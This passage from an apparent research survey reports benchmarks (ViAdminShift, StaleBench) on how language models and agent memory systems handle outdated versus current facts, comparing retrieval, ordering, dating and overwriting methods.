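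The five models that had stored the reform were Muse-Glimmer-30B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They may have done better because their stored knowledge supported the new passage. But they differ from the small models in size or developer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that knowledge from general ability. Testing models of the same size and family, with training cutoffs just before and just after the reform, would separate the two better.

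ViAdminShift does not show whether DynamicQA or MuLan is right. To compare changeable with fixed facts, researchers need passages that contradict both kinds, but a fixed fact has no real newer answer to put in a passage.

### An agent's memory with several versions of a fact

A prompt can also contain old and new statements because a system has stored both. An agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, often keeps notes in a memory and retrieves those most similar to a question. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of a memory that contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a later note, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Both notes match a question about the cyclist's current team roughly equally well.

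StaleBench uses 892 facts from TempLAMA that had one answer in each year and changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. The memory receives short statements in the order they became true, and then a question such as "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?" Murshed used 424 facts to adjust the retrieval methods and 468 to test them. The statement most similar to the question was outdated for 53% of the test questions.

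Two language models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, then wrote answers using the retrieved statements. The table compares four ways of managing the memory. "Current first" is the share of questions for which the top statement was current, and the other columns show the share of correct answers, with and without the year beside each statement.

| Memory | Current first | Qwen, no years | GLM, no years | Qwen, years | GLM, years |
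|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, sort by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Keep everything, put the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Keep everything, match the name and sort by date | 98.9% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Match the name and overwrite older statements | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The last two methods return the same top statement for every question and differ only in whether older versions follow it, so the older versions must cause the gap of 66 points for Qwen and 30 for GLM. This is strong evidence that finding the current statement is not enough if the prompt also contains an outdated one without a date.

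The order of the statements explains much of Qwen's difficulty. Putting the newer statement first lowered its accuracy by 23 points compared with sorting by similarity. When Murshed reversed this order, accuracy was 14 points higher than with sorting by similarity. Su and colleagues also found an effect of order. When the contradicting evidence came last, Llama 2 7B kept its remembered answer in 56% of cases and the 70B version in 39%.

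Adding years nearly eliminated the problem in StaleBench, but in ViAdminShift, adding dates to the passages recovered at most 4 points for the small models. StaleBench tested larger models and used single-sentence statements, while ViAdminShift used passages of up to 1,250 characters. The models' stored knowledge may also matter. Without the memory, Qwen answered 9% of StaleBench's questions correctly and GLM 24%, so most of the conflict was between sentences in the prompt. The small models in ViAdminShift had stored the old map, which agreed with the old passage.

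### Keeping only the newest statement

Overwriting works only if the system recognises that two statements describe the same fact. Murshed made this harder by using short names after the first mention, such as "Ebrard" for the Mexican politician Marcelo Ebrard. A method that looked for exact full names put the current statement first for 97.2% of questions before this change and 16.9% after it. Approximate name matching raised this to 71.4%, or 83.1% when the system also used approximate matching to interpret the question.

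Murshed also tested existing memory systems on 150 of the facts, with full names and no years, and had Qwen write the answers from what each system returned. With a memory that kept everything and sorted by similarity, 57.3% of the answers were correct.

- Release 2.0.11 of Mem0 scored 62.7%. It only adds memories when new statements arrive, although an older release also updated them.
- Graphiti marks older statements as invalid, but its default search ignores the marks. It scored 59.3%, and 89.3% once Murshed put valid statements first.
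- LangMem scored 83.3% when Qwen managed the memory. With GLM in that role it scored 61.3%, because GLM tended to combine old and new versions into one history.
- ERASE, which Murshed rebuilt from its published description, asks a language model to edit or delete related memories. It scored 98.0% with GLM as the editor and 86.7% with Qwen, which also deleted facts that the new statement did not concern.

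These scores come from one small sample, and a different model writing the answers could change the order of the systems.

A memory system that overwrites by order of arrival keeps the last statement it received, even if that statement is outdated and the system recognizes related statements perfectly. When Murshed made the outdated statement arrive last for half the facts, the score of the method that matches exact full names fell from 97.2% to 48.6%. Overwriting only when the incoming statement had a later date kept the score at 97.2%, but this depends on correct dates. If the system overwrites the newer statement by mistake, the prompt contains no contradiction to alert the model.
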